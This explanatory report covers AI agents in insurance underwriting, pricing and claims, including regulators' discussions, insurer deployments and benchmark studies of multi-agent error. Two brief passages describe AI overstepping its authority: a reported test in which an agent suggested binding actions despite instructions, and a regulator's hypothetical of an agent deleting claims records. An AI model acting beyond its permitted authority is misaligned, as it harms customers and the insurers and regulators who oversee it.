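# AI agents in insurance underwriting, pricing and claims decisions

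## How insurers decide, and what an AI agent changes

An insurer takes on the risk of a loss in return for a payment, the premium. Underwriting is the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. Pricing sets the premium for a given risk. A claims decision comes later, after a loss: whether the policy covers it, how much to pay, and whether to investigate or deny. Insurers have priced with statistical models for decades, and most now use or plan to use some form of AI; Lawson, Wang and Hopkins, in *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, give the shares from US regulators' surveys as 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. The newer arrival is the AI agent, a system that works through steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as databases or payment systems, usually with a language model at its core. (In the insurance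 trade an "agent" is normally a person who sells policies. Here the word means software.)

### One home policy, from application to claim

When a buyer wants to insure a house with an ageing roof, the insurer asks for their date of birth, job and past claims, the year the house was built, the type and age of the roof, the condition of the wiring, the breed of any dogs and the distance to the nearest fire hydrant. *A Shopping Tool for Homeowners Insurance* (2014) lists three pages of such questions. It is a consumer guide from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators coordinate.

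The insurer also collects information that the buyer doesn't see. It may buy a report of earlier claims from a shared industry database, or a credit-based insurance score, which uses a person's borrowing history to estimate how likely that person is to file a claim. It may also examine images of the house taken from above. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society, speaking in July 2026 to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), gave the example of an insurer that judges the shape of his roof from satellite images. He would want to know that it had looked at his roof and not his neighbour's, and to be able to contest the result.

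The underwriter uses this file to decide whether to accept the buyer, refuse, or accept on worse terms. A refusal can also make it harder to get a mortgage, since the lender will want enough insurance on the house to pay off the loan.

The insurer then sets the price. A premium is an estimate of future cost, and regulators do not let insurers use it to recover past losses. According to the NAIC's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), it generally contains expected losses, the cost of handling claims, the cost of selling and running the policy, and a provision for profit and contingencies. Expected loss, usually the largest part, is each possible loss's probability times its cost, added together. If a house has a 1 in 250 chance each year of a $200,000 fire and a 1 in 20 chance of a $6,000 burst pipe, its expected loss is $800 plus $300, or $1,100 a year.

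Nobody knows those probabilities for a single house, so insurers estimate them for groups of houses that share characteristics, called rating factors. For instance, clay tile roofs resist fire better than architectural shingles, so houses with them usually have lower premiums, all else being equal. Insurers commonly multiply a base rate by a number for each factor. With invented numbers, a base rate of $1,200 multiplied by 0.9 for clay tile and 1.2 for location gives a premium of $1,296.

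A mistake in any of these inputs costs the homeowner money every year, and the bill rarely shows it. According to the NAIC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2026), the scoring company FICO estimates that about 85% of home insurers use these scores where states allow it, and an outdated or wrong credit report can change the outcome. Consumers generally have a right to be told when credit information counted against them and to dispute errors in the report.

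When hail damages a roof, the insurer first settles the cause, because the most common type of US home policy covers the building against any cause it doesn't exclude, and it often excludes floods, earthquakes and mould. The amount depends on the policy's wording, which few people read before they need it. Suppose a new roof costs $20,000, the old one was halfway through its life, and the policy has a $2,000 deductible, the part of a loss that the owner pays. If the policy covers replacement cost, the insurer owes $18,000, though many such policies pay only the depreciated amount until the owner begins or completes the repairs. If it covers "actual cash value", the insurer subtracts another $10,000 for wear and owes $8,000. An adjuster, the person who assesses the claim, works from photographs, notes and estimates, and has some latitude. Liu reminded regulators that different examiners may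 reach different outcomes on an identical claim, so the human process that AI replaces also has some randomness.

In life insurance, the underwriting and claims decisions are more closely linked. Underwriters traditionally wanted a physical examination with blood and urine tests. Some now rely instead on prescription histories, driving records and predictive models, which can cut the wait from several weeks to a few hours, according to the NAIC's *Accelerated Underwriting* (2026). But the application remains part of the contract. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Consumer's Guide to Purchasing Life Insurance* (2021) warns that a misstatement on it might leave the family with a refund of premiums instead of the sum insured. Insurers can usually contest a policy only in its first two years, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Virginia Consumer's Guide for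 Life Insurance*. If the insured person dies within that time, an error that was in the file from the start can surface when they are no longer there to explain it.

### Who regulates insurers

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. The Supreme Court held in 1944 that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce, and so open to federal regulation, but Congress left regulation to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Each state has a commissioner (the title varies), whom the governor appoints or the public elects. The commissioner's staff review insurers' rates, before or after they take effect depending on the state, and separately examine how companies treat customers. The NAIC drafts model laws and guidance, which bind nobody until a state adopts them. Its officials Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance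 Regulation*, state the rule that matters most for AI: existing insurance law applies whether a human, an algorithm or an outside supplier makes the decision. In the European Union, national authorities supervise insurers day to day under common EU rules. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, coordinates them and issued an opinion on AI in 2025. The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the insurance uses it classes as high-risk.

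### Where risk classification ends and unfair discrimination begins

Insurers treat people differently by design, and the law expects them to. Suppose half of a town's houses cost $600 a year to insure and the other half $1,400. An insurer that charges everyone $1,000 loses the $600 houses as soon as a rival offers to insure them for $700. Only the $1,400 houses stay, so the insurer's average cost rises to $1,400 and it has to raise its price. Insurers call this adverse selection. Kay Noonan, the NAIC's general counsel, told the NAIC's *Special (EX) Committee on Race and Insurance Property/Casualty Workstream* (2024) that failing to discriminate also does damage, because of adverse selection and the risk that people drop cover they need.

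The legal ban on unfair discrimination has two parts, and the first concerns evidence. Nearly every state requires that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The last requirement means that an insurer may not charge similar risks differently without an actuarial or other justifiable basis. The Michigan Administrative Code, for example, describes such a basis as a reasonable classification system, sound actuarial principles, and credible statistics on losses and expenses (or, for new kinds of coverage, reasonable expectations). An insurer may therefore give a discount for clay tile if the loss data support it, but may not add a surcharge to one of two identical houses without supporting data.

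The other part is a list of characteristics that insurers may not use however well they predict losses. States widely bar rating by race, religion and national origin, and restrict the use of gender, disability, genetic characteristics and credit scores to varying degrees. The short definition in the NAIC's *Race and Insurance* (2026) is less clear, because it says unfair discrimination involves factors that are "not actuarially justified and are socially or legally unacceptable". Read literally, the "and" would permit a forbidden factor that is actuarially justified. Noonan more accurately describes legislatures as prohibiting some factors regardless of actuarial soundness.

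Nobody has settled nationally how the two parts apply when a neutral factor stands in for a forbidden one. Critics argue that credit-based scores may hurt minority and low-income customers most, though no insurer includes race in the formula. Some lawyers say such proxy discrimination requires intent, while others say the effect is enough. Noonan called the question particularly troubling for AI, which operates without intent. Robert Gordon of APCIA, the insurers' trade association, defended the traditional test before the same NAIC committee. That test only compares rates with expected costs. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor, argued at the same session that pricing by risk is a tool of insurance regulation, not its purpose, and that legislatures often override it, for example when they stop health insurers from charging sick people more.

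Kochenburger is right that a legislature can draw the line wherever it likes. It is much less clear what existing statutes already forbid. That question matters more as models take in more data, because a model can find a proxy that no employee chose or noticed. Colorado has passed a law on this.

### Prediction, generation and action

On 13 August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency that specialises in insurers, gave the NAIC's working group provisional definitions of three kinds of AI. An insurer could use all three on the same hail claim.

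Predictive AI uses data to estimate, sort, score or flag something. For example, a fraud model compares the hail claim with past claims and returns a score, and a high score sends the file to an investigator. Generative AI creates new content from the information it receives. It might summarize the ten or twenty notes in an adjuster's file, and the summary can sound confident even where it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a sequence of steps toward a goal, and may look things up, update systems, route work or start the next stage of a process. An agent might read the hail claim, check the policy, obtain the fraud score, write the summary, set the amount and send the payment.

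As that example suggests, an agent may contain the other two. It then has their faults, such as a biased score or an invented detail in a summary, as well as those that come from taking actions.

A fraud model can only return a score, though that score can do great harm when software applies it automatically to thousands of claims. The insurer tests whether the score is accurate and fair, watches for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes), and decides how to act on it. An agent needs a login, so someone has to decide which records it may read or change, how much money it may send, and who must approve each type of action. Imsirovic advised matching the level of approval to the action, since looking up information is not the same as changing coverage or issuing a payment, according to the draft minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*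 (2026).

The other new problem is that an agent's mistakes can be hard to reverse. An insurer can recompute a wrong score, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong bank account, and a homeowner whose claim was mistakenly denied may already have borrowed money to pay for the roof. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, gave Imsirovic an extreme example. If a chatbot misleads a customer, an employee can correct the damage, but an agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage could do damage from which the whole enterprise cannot recover. Insurers also have less time to notice errors, because one error can cause others over several steps before a person intervenes. They therefore need a log of each action, a way to stop the process and a tested way to return to a safe state.

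An insurer can also change what an agent is able to do without changing the model. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models carried out simulated cyberattacks. Raising the models' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) improved performance by 59% with no retraining. Better tools or wider permissions can have a similar effect, so he argued that approving the model may not be the same as approving the deployment. The institute also found that the number of servers through which agents can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a single year. Those figures cover developers in general and are weak evidence about insurers, whose agents, according to Imsirovic, are still mostly in early pilots.

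### AM Best's five factors

None of the three labels shows how much is at stake. For that Imsirovic offered five factors, each of which applies to the hail claim:

- Importance of the decision: how directly does the output affect a consumer or a financial outcome? Paying or denying a claim is near the top of any scale.
- Autonomy: does the system assist a person, inform a decision or carry it out?
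- Explainability: can the insurer reconstruct why the system paid $8,000 and not $18,000?
- Speed of change: how quickly can behaviour shift, whether through slow drift or overnight, when a supplier updates the model?
- Dependence on third parties: how far can the insurer test, challenge and override a system that another company built?

Controls should tighten as a system's stakes, autonomy, speed of change or dependence on third parties increase, and as it becomes harder to explain. AM Best's slides plot stakes against autonomy. An underwriting research assistant is low on both. A tool that extracts facts from medical records for an underwriter has little autonomy but a large effect on the applicant, so the reviewer needs enough time, information and authority to question it. Automated processing of endorsements (changes to a policy's terms) has more autonomy but lower stakes. Agents that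 route and pay claims, or make underwriting decisions on their own, are high on both and fall in what AM Best calls the "most demanding governance zone".

AM Best presented the factors as material for discussion, without weights or thresholds, and they do not affect how it rates insurers. Two companies could apply them in good faith to the same claims agent and choose different controls. The factors are still a better guide than the type of technology. A credit-based score that automatically raises the premium on every renewal can matter far more to customers than an agent that answers questions about opening hours. Imsirovic also said that predictive AI is not inherently lower risk and that agentic AI is not automatically unacceptable.

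## What insurers have handed to AI agents so far

Insurers have given AI agents a lot of reading and checking to do, but very few final decisions to make. In the deployments that companies describe in most detail, the software sorts applications, pulls facts out of documents or recommends a payment, and an employee then accepts, changes or rejects the result. The clearest exception is a pet insurance system that Allianz runs in Germany, though Allianz doesn't describe it as an agent.

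Nearly all the performance figures come from the insurers themselves, several of them from calls with investors. They are useful for learning what a system does and who signs off, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works because the company chose both the measure and the comparison.

### Applications and underwriting

A commercial insurance application, known in the trade as a submission, usually arrives as a broker's email with forms, property lists and records of past losses attached. Someone has to get the facts in these documents into the insurer's systems before an underwriter can judge the risk. *Submission intake is insurance transformation's biggest headache* (Davis, 2026) reports insurance leaders' view that AI produces returns first in document intake, although it still stalls in places. Intake is a sensible place to start because an employee can compare an extracted figure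 with the original page, and a mistake does little harm if someone catches it before the insurer offers cover.

AI use in underwriting at AIG, a large US commercial insurer, is among the better documented. In spring 2025 Carrier Management (2025) reported that software was reading, reviewing and prioritising submissions before underwriters in AIG's private-company and not-for-profit business got to their desks. AIG built the tool, now called AIG Assist, with the AI company Anthropic and the data-software company Palantir. By November 2025 it was processing 100% of "applicable" submissions in that business, according to Reinsurance News, and AIG had begun using it at Lexington, its excess and surplus unit, which insures risks that ordinary insurers turn down. Insurance-Canada.ca's *AIG’s GenAI Deployment Sees Outcomes ‘Beyond Expectations’* (2026) reports a rollout to seven more lines of business,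 with more planned for 2026.

The most specific results come from Lexington's middle-market property business. *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026) reports that Peter Zaffino, AIG's chief executive, told investors the tool had helped the unit quote 30% more submissions, cut underwriters' time to quote by 55% and increased the "binding" of submissions (committing to provide the cover) by about 40%. Musselwhite gives no starting values, and the percentages are ambiguous. If time to quote meant hours of labour, a 55% cut would let the same staff quote about 2.2 times as many submissions, yet quotes rose by only 30%. The measure may include waiting time, or underwriters may spend the saved hours on something else. The 40% could mean 40% more policies, in which case the share of quotes that became policies rose by about 8%, or it could mean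 that the share itself rose by 40%.

None of these numbers shows whether the tool helps AIG choose better risks. An insurer finds that out when the claims come in, which can take years.

AI probably contributed less to another of AIG's figures, the growth in submissions to Lexington. Lexington received 26% more submissions than a year earlier, and Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026) reports that it had passed 370,000 and aimed to reach 500,000 by 2030. Brokers send submissions, so the count depends heavily on how many clients need surplus cover. A faster insurer may attract more submissions, but AIG's tool can't be credited with the whole increase.

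AIG describes AIG Assist as a generative AI tool. The company's AI agents are a later project that was in beta testing in May 2026. In the planned system, one agent extracts data from the submission, another evaluates the risk against AIG's underwriting guidelines, and another compares the price with the company's targets for its whole portfolio. A coordinating agent combines their work for the underwriter. Zaffino said that people would be able to watch each agent's activity and step in, and that human oversight would remain essential. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG*, a trade analysis, also describes the system as under development. AIG's good results therefore come from AIG Assist, which prepares files for underwriters, and are not yet evidence about teams of agents.

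Other insurers seem even more cautious. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told state regulators in August 2026 that companies typically say they either don't use AI for underwriting or monitor it when they do. The usual use is turning unstructured documents into structured data, according to the NAIC's draft minutes.

Allstate uses an AI agent at the start of the process, when customers first make contact. Its customer service agent, Ask Allstate, handles a variety of inquiries. In November 2026, chief executive Tom Wilson said that a personal assistant able to carry out transactions for customers would follow early in 2027, and that the company was still testing its algorithms (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*). It will also work with assistants that customers already use. Some of Allstate's applications may then pass from one machine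 to another, and Wilson said the company now markets to machines as well as people.

### Why insurers keep agents away from prices

None of the announcements from AIG, Allianz, Allstate and State Farm describes an agent that sets a customer's premium. The closest is AIG's benchmarking agent, which compares a price with a target and leaves the decision to the underwriter.

One reason is that computers already do the calculation. When someone asks for a car insurance quote, a rating program multiplies the base rate by the factors in a fraction of a second, and it gives the same answer every time. A language model would be slower and more expensive, and might quote different prices for identical drivers. An insurer that wants better prices will usually gain more by improving the statistical model behind the factors. State Farm, for example, says it is building pricing models with more advanced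 data, including driving data that customers choose to share.

American law is another reason. In most states a home or car insurer files its rates with the regulator, along with the rating factors and supporting evidence, and must then charge what the filed formula produces. If an agent read an applicant's file and chose a price, the insurer would be charging a rate it never filed, even if that price was more accurate. The insurer would have to file again to change the formula, and in some states wait for approval.

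An actuary, a specialist in estimating future losses, normally prepares or reviews that filing and must be able to defend it. The standard tool is the generalized linear model, a statistical model that yields a number for each factor. The actuary can show the regulator the number for clay tile roofs and the loss data behind it. An agent's reasoning about one applicant gives the regulator nothing comparable to check. The NAIC's draft questionnaire on insurers' AI counts generalized linear models in a separate column and warns that they too can cause unfair discrimination.

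Pricing mistakes also affect more customers than claims mistakes. An agent that underpays one claim harms one customer, and an adjuster can reopen the file. If a pricing agent overcharged 100,000 policyholders by $40 each, the insurer would owe $4 million in refunds and would probably have to explain the error to several regulators.

Filing rules can't explain insurers' caution everywhere. EU law generally bars member states from requiring advance approval of premiums, and US surplus lines insurers such as Lexington are mostly free of rate filing. Underwriters of large commercial risks also use more judgement in setting prices. I expect pricing agents to appear there first, and AIG's test fits that expectation.

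An agent that reads applications can change a premium even if the insurer keeps agents out of pricing. In the earlier home policy example, the factor for a clay tile roof was 0.9 and the premium was $1,296. If an agent misread the roof as shingle, with a factor of 1.0, the premium under the approved formula would be $1,440.

### Project Nemo

Allianz's Project Nemo in Australia is the best-described case of several agents working on one claims decision. Allianz launched it in July 2025, after less than 100 days of work, for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. When a storm cuts the power, thousands of households may claim at once for spoiled food, which home contents insurance typically covers. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, such claims could take four days or more before Nemo, because claims teams were busy with more complicated damage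 from the same storm.

The company illustrates it with a customer, Laura, who loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide and files a claim online. Seven agents then handle the file:

- The planner agent, which is the coordinating agent, starts the workflow.
- The cyber agent oversees data security.
- The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoilage in severe weather.
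- The weather agent looks for bad weather that could explain the loss.
- The fraud agent screens the claim for anything suspicious.
- The payout agent works out the amount and reports it to the planner.
- The audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary of the other agents' decisions.

A claims professional reads the summary and decides whether to pay. Allianz puts the time from filing to that review at under five minutes.

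Food spoilage is a good choice for a first attempt. The questions are narrow, and the insurer can check some of the answers against outside records, such as weather data. The limit caps Allianz's loss on any single wrong payment at AUD 500. Claims also arrive in surges, when human staff are scarcest.

Allianz's accounts of the human check differ. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said in the launch article that payout decisions are never automated, by design. A later account, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, last updated in March 2026, mentions only that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Both accounts can be true, but checking every payment mainly protects Allianz from paying claims it doesn't owe, while checking rejections protects customers from wrongful refusals. Policyholders fight over refusals, as the disputes about algorithmic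 denials in US health insurance show. Allianz also says it trains staff to challenge the agents' recommendations, and that its dashboards compare the AI's outputs with final claim outcomes.

The headline result is an 80% cut in processing and settlement time, but the two articles give different baselines. The later article says the time fell from around seven days to less than one, which is a cut of at least 86%. The launch article gives a baseline of four days or more, and an 80% cut from four days leaves about 19 hours, which is consistent with less than one day. Allianz may have measured different periods.

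These spoiled-food claims used to take four days because staff dealt with other work first, and that matters more than the exact percentage. Allianz could probably have saved much of the time without agents, by using a simple rule to pay small claims first. If the agents finish in five minutes and the customer still waits hours, most of the remaining delay comes from human review and payment. The speed figure doesn't show whether the agents judge claims well, and neither article reports how many claims Nemo has handled, how often reviewers overruled it, or how many of its recommendations were wrong.

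Nemo handles real claims but does not appear to be deployed at scale. In April 2026, Allianz Australia (2026) still described it as "piloted in Australia", with the potential to shorten processing. Allianz has said it is exploring the same design for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage assessments.

### Other claims work

The pet insurance system in Germany does more on its own. A customer uploads a vet's invoice, software reads the text, and AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy. Uncertain cases go to a person. According to Allianz, the system processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with no human action (straight-through processing) and paid simple ones within a few hours. The company says it tells customers when it may handle a case fully automatically and that they can always reach a person.

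Allianz lets a fixed sequence of checks finish about half of its pet claims, but at launch it required a person to approve every payment its seven agents recommended. An insurer's use of the word "agent" therefore doesn't reliably show how much it has let software decide.

Car claims are harder, because someone often has to decide who was at fault. Zurich has developed ZuriFault, an agentic system that analyses claims data and documents to help adjusters decide liability, according to Coverager's *AIG to roll out AIG Assist across Lexington by end of 2025*. In Austria, the Insurance Copilot that Allianz introduced in 2024 answers adjusters' questions about a car claim, which saves them a long search. In both cases the adjuster remains in charge. Gülen (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Allianz team up to bring transparent AI* that Allianz's partnership with Anthropic, announced in January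 2026, aims to go further and automate car and health claims with a human in the loop.

State Farm (2026), the largest car and home insurer in the United States, said in May that its claims staff make the coverage and payment decisions, while its tools help with intake, triage (sorting claims by urgency and difficulty) and documentation. It was also piloting a virtual assistant that takes the customer's first report of a loss and connects them to support.

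Fraud detection is an older use of AI, and Imsirovic listed it with pricing among the foundational uses. Typically, a model scores a claim and an investigator decides what to do next. Nemo's fraud agent runs this check as one step in a longer workflow.

The named systems had reached these stages at the time of the latest announcements:

| System | What it does | Stage | Who makes the final decision |
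|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz pet claims, Germany | Reads invoices and settles claims | At scale (49.7% of 2025 claims) | Software, or an employee if it is uncertain |
| AIG Assist | Reads and ranks commercial submissions | In use in several lines | Underwriter |
| Ask Allstate | Answers customers' inquiries | Launched | No underwriting or claims decision described |
| Project Nemo | Checks food-spoilage claims under AUD 500 | Live, but still a pilot in April 2026 | Claims professional |
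| AIG's team of agents | Evaluates risks and compares prices | Beta test in May 2026 | Underwriter |
| State Farm's loss-reporting assistant | Takes the first report of a loss | Pilot in May 2026 | Claims professional |
| Allstate's personal assistant | Carries out customers' transactions | Planned for early 2027 | Not yet clear |
| Allianz and Anthropic, car and health claims | Automates steps in a claim | Announced in January 2026 | Human in the loop |

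### How common agents are

Outside evidence supports a cautious reading of these announcements. Imsirovic told the regulators that agentic AI was less widespread than generative AI, partly because insurers worried about operational and regulatory problems. He said it was still mostly in early pilots, and most of the deployments he saw were in lower-stakes roles, such as chatbots for common questions or research assistants.

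He said AM Best has no official process for collecting data on AI governance, so he was relying on conversations, and some companies volunteer more than others. When regulators asked about written procedures, he said he hadn't seen much documentation. Insurers most consistently told him that a human is in the loop, but that doesn't show whether reviewers study each file or approve it with little scrutiny.

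Others in the industry give similar accounts. Chris Newman, who runs ACORD Solutions Group, told a conference in autumn 2026 that insurers were "beginning to look toward" agentic AI (Blosfield, 2026, *Insurance AI's Next Test*). He blamed the slow progress on unreliable data and on the money insurers have already spent on policy systems they want to keep. His company sells to insurers, so his diagnosis may be partly a sales pitch, but a seller would have more reason to exaggerate their progress than to understate it. The consultancy BCG found that most insurers in its peer group were at an early stage. The Australian insurer Suncorp says it is still exploring agentic AI, after spreading other AI across the company.

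Surveys give much larger numbers because they count insurers that use any generative AI, including those without agents. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), with responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries, found that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) puts the share at 65%, with another 23% planning to use it within three years. Of the reported uses, 64% were internal, such as document analysis, coding assistance and data extraction, and 36% were customer-facing.

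The American survey figures quoted earlier are broader still. They cover any kind of AI that a company uses or plans to use, so they don't measure how many insurers let software pay a claim.

The NAIC may soon collect better data through a draft questionnaire that 12 states have been testing. Insurers count their models separately for underwriting, ratemaking, claims, fraud and other functions, but the form has a single column for "Generative/Agentic AI Models". An insurer with five tools that summarise adjusters' notes would enter the same number as one with five agents that settle claims. Separate columns for the two types would add little work for insurers and would show regulators which companies to look at first.

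### Jobs

In September 2026 State Farm announced that it would add about 3,000 people to its claims workforce of 30,000 during 2027. Insurance Journal's *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (2026) reports that the company expects to hire about 5,500 claims staff, to replace people who leave as well as to grow. The company attributed the expansion to its own growth, new vehicle technology, changing repair methods and more severe weather. State Farm handles nearly 11 million claims a year, or about 370 for each current claims employee.

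The plan is good evidence that AI has not yet allowed State Farm, the largest US home and car insurer, to manage with fewer claims staff. The tools may still save labour, since State Farm might otherwise have needed to hire even more. The plan also doesn't reflect staffing across the whole company. A year earlier, WGLT (2025), a public radio station in Illinois, reported that State Farm had set up a voluntary staff reduction process and had not ruled out layoffs.

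Farmers, another large US insurer, reports that it cut the servicing workload of the human agents who sell its policies by 35% without eliminating any roles, according to Davis (2026), *How Farmers used AI to free up 16.4 million agent hours*. AIG has likewise presented its tools as a way to grow. At its 2025 investor day, one speaker asked whether a language model could give a person five times the output in half the time, as Insurance Journal's *AIG* (2025) reported. A year later, Lexington's middle-market property business was quoting 30% more submissions, which is a real gain if the tool caused it but far less than a fivefold increase.

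Insurers have reason to publicise hiring and to say less about jobs they leave unfilled. The NAIC's draft questionnaire includes a question on whether they reduced staff when they introduced an AI system that affects consumers.

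## How several agents make one decision, and how errors pass between them

Splitting a decision among several agents lets an insurer give each agent a narrow task, test it separately and limit what it can access or change. But most of the agents never see the original evidence. They work from what an earlier agent wrote, so an early mistake can reach the customer even if every later step works correctly.

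### The parts of a workflow

A life insurer might divide an application among seven parts:

| Part | Kind of software | Receives | Produces | May change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Language model, or a program with a fixed order of steps | The application and the other parts' results | Instructions to the other parts | The order of steps; it can also refer the case to a person |
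| Document reader | Language model | Medical records and the application form | A list of conditions, medicines and dates | Entries in the applicant's file |
| Data gatherer | Language model with database logins, or a simple script | The applicant's identity and a list of questions | Prescription history and driving record | It can add to the file but not edit it |
| Risk scorer | Statistical model | Entries in the file | A risk score | Nothing else |
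| Pricing step | Fixed rules | The score, age and sum insured | A premium | Nothing else |
| Checking agent | Usually a language model | The file entries, score and premium | An approval or a list of problems | Nothing, but it can send the case back |
| Letter writer | Language model | The result and the reasons for it | A letter to the applicant | Nothing, and it sends the letter only after approval |

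The risk scorer and the pricing step are an older kind of software that gives the same output for the same input. The insurer adds language models because a statistical model can't read eighty pages of doctors' notes.

The coordinating agent doesn't have to be a language model. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) uses a program that moves each case in a fixed order from intake to analysis, critique, revision and a draft decision, which only a human underwriter can make final. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) presents a workflow for actuarial modelling in which the agents communicate only through a central hub.

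The last column of the table matters most for safety. In Roy and Singh's tests, an agent without a checker suggested actions beyond its authority in 7 of 25 attempts, although its instructions told it not to make binding decisions. The suggestions could do little harm because the agent's tools could only read data and its output form had no field for a binding action, protections that an insurer lacks if it relies on instructions alone.

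### How a ten-day prescription becomes a long-term treatment

Suppose a 46-year-old woman applies for $500,000 of life cover for 20 years. Two years ago her doctor prescribed ten days of prednisone, a steroid, for a chest infection. One page of her medical records lists the drug, the dose and the start date, but the length of the course appears only in a letter forty pages later. The agent that reads the documents must fill in a duration field, and it enters "long-term".

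Underwriters pay attention to long-term steroid treatment because it often goes with a serious chronic illness, such as severe asthma or an autoimmune disease. The data gatherer looks up the applicant's prescription history, finds that she bought prednisone once, and reports the drug as confirmed. Two sources now appear to agree. The report is accurate, but the database shows only that she took the drug, not for how long.

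The risk scorer puts her risk of death at 150% of the standard rate for her age, which is reasonable for someone who takes steroids for years. The pricing step multiplies the standard premium, say $800 a year, by 1.5 and gets $1,200. The checking agent confirms that the score follows from the file entries and the premium follows from the score. The letter writer then drafts a letter offering her cover at $1,200 a year, citing her "ongoing steroid treatment". If she accepts, she will pay $8,000 too much over 20 years.

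An insurer that tested each part separately would find nothing wrong with the risk scorer, the pricing step or the letter writer. A human underwriter who approved the case from the summary would see that the same two sources agree. The applicant could spot the mistake if the letter mentions steroids. If it refers only to her "medical history", she has little information to help her find the mistake, and the insurer needs its action log to find out which agent made it. When such misreadings are more common for one group of people than another, discrimination can build up as agents pass them on.

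### Why small error rates add up

Suppose the document reader, data gatherer, risk scorer, pricing step and letter writer each get 98% of applications right, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance that all five are right is 0.98^5, or about 90%, so about 960 of every 10,000 applications would contain a mistake. To get 99% of applications right, the insurer would need each step to be right 99.8% of the time.

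If a checking agent catches 60% of the faulty cases, and the insurer fixes those without breaking any others, about 385 faulty cases remain and the share of correct cases rises to about 96%. A second checker that independently caught 60% of the remainder would raise that share to about 98.5%.

Real mistakes are rarely independent, which can raise or lower these figures. If the same illegible scans cause errors at all five steps, the mistakes fall in the same few files, and the chain could be right in as many as 98% of cases. But a checker that does poorly on the same files as the document reader will miss many of the reader's mistakes. If the checker's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, only about 92% of cases come out right, and a second checker that misses the same mistakes adds nothing.

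The calculation also treats every mistake as fatal. Some are harmless, such as a misspelt street name, and a few cancel each other out.

### What agents got wrong on insurance tasks

The experiments closest to the life insurance example deal with commercial underwriting and claims. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a single agent does underwriting work. The team, from the AI data company Snorkel AI, worked with professional underwriters to invent an insurer with written guidelines and a database of nine tables. They gave 13 models 300 tasks, such as deciding whether the insurer wants a certain type of business or what deductible to offer. Another model played the human underwriter and answered the agent's questions. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 90% of the tasks right, and the two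 weakest got 30%.

All 13 models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the kinds of mistake they made are more useful than their scores. In 58% to 66% of cases where the task was to suggest other types of cover, two of the smaller models recommended products that the insurer didn't sell. Those products are common elsewhere in the industry, so the models were probably relying on general knowledge rather than the guidelines. The document reader's mistake could easily have the same cause. Many people who take prednisone take it for years, so a model that fills a gap from general knowledge may well guess "long-term".

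Agents also made at least one failed tool call, such as a faulty database query, in 32% of conversations. The better models tended to notice the error and try again.

Dsouza and colleagues ran the tasks up to four times, and the share that the two best models got right every time was roughly 20% lower than the share they got right once. If the failures were purely random, a model that is right 90% of the time would get all four attempts right on only 66% of tasks, which is a bigger drop. So some of the mistakes were random, and an insurer could find them by running a file twice and comparing the answers, but the others would recur on every run.

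Roy and Singh tested the effect of adding a checking agent on 500 commercial cases from a Snorkel AI dataset. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 first handled the cases alone. They then added a critic, which was the same model instructed to act as a sceptical reviewer and check every stated fact against the submission. The first agent could then revise its draft once. The share of correct decisions rose from 92% to 96%, and the share of cases with invented details fell from 11.3% to 3.8%. The number of risky applications that the agent would wrongly have accepted fell from 18 to 5. The critic added five minutes and 26 cents to each case, which is little compared with the cost of an underwriter's time.

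The critic caught 87% of genuine issues, and the agent then fixed 91% of what the critic flagged, which should have removed about 79% of the issues. But the share of wrong decisions only halved, from 8% to 4%. Presumably many of the issues the critic caught were too small to change a decision, and it was worse at catching the ones that did. An insurer estimating how many wrong decisions a checker will prevent should therefore plan on something closer to 50% than 87%.

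The critic also missed things that the agent missed. In one case, a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special underwriting rule, and neither fully recognised this. Roy and Singh describe their results as upper bounds because the files were tidier than real submissions and followed one insurer's guidelines.

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of claims decisions from Fudan University and Nanjing University, shows how errors accumulate within a single claim. It contains 3,780 car, property and health claims. For each one, a model judges a series of narrow rules (such as whether the customer disclosed a relevant fact), then broader questions such as the cause of the loss, then whether to pay and how much. The best accuracy on single rules was 95.5%. Each claim has about 23 rules, so if mistakes were independent, a model with that accuracy would get every rule right on about 35% of claims.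 The best of the six models did so on 36.9%.

Four human claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the groups of related cases. They scored 94% on single rules, slightly worse than the best model, but got every rule right in 92% of claims. Their mistakes were concentrated in a few files, while the models' mistakes were scattered over most of them. This makes the models' mistakes much harder to deal with, because a reviewer can't set aside the difficult files and trust the rest.

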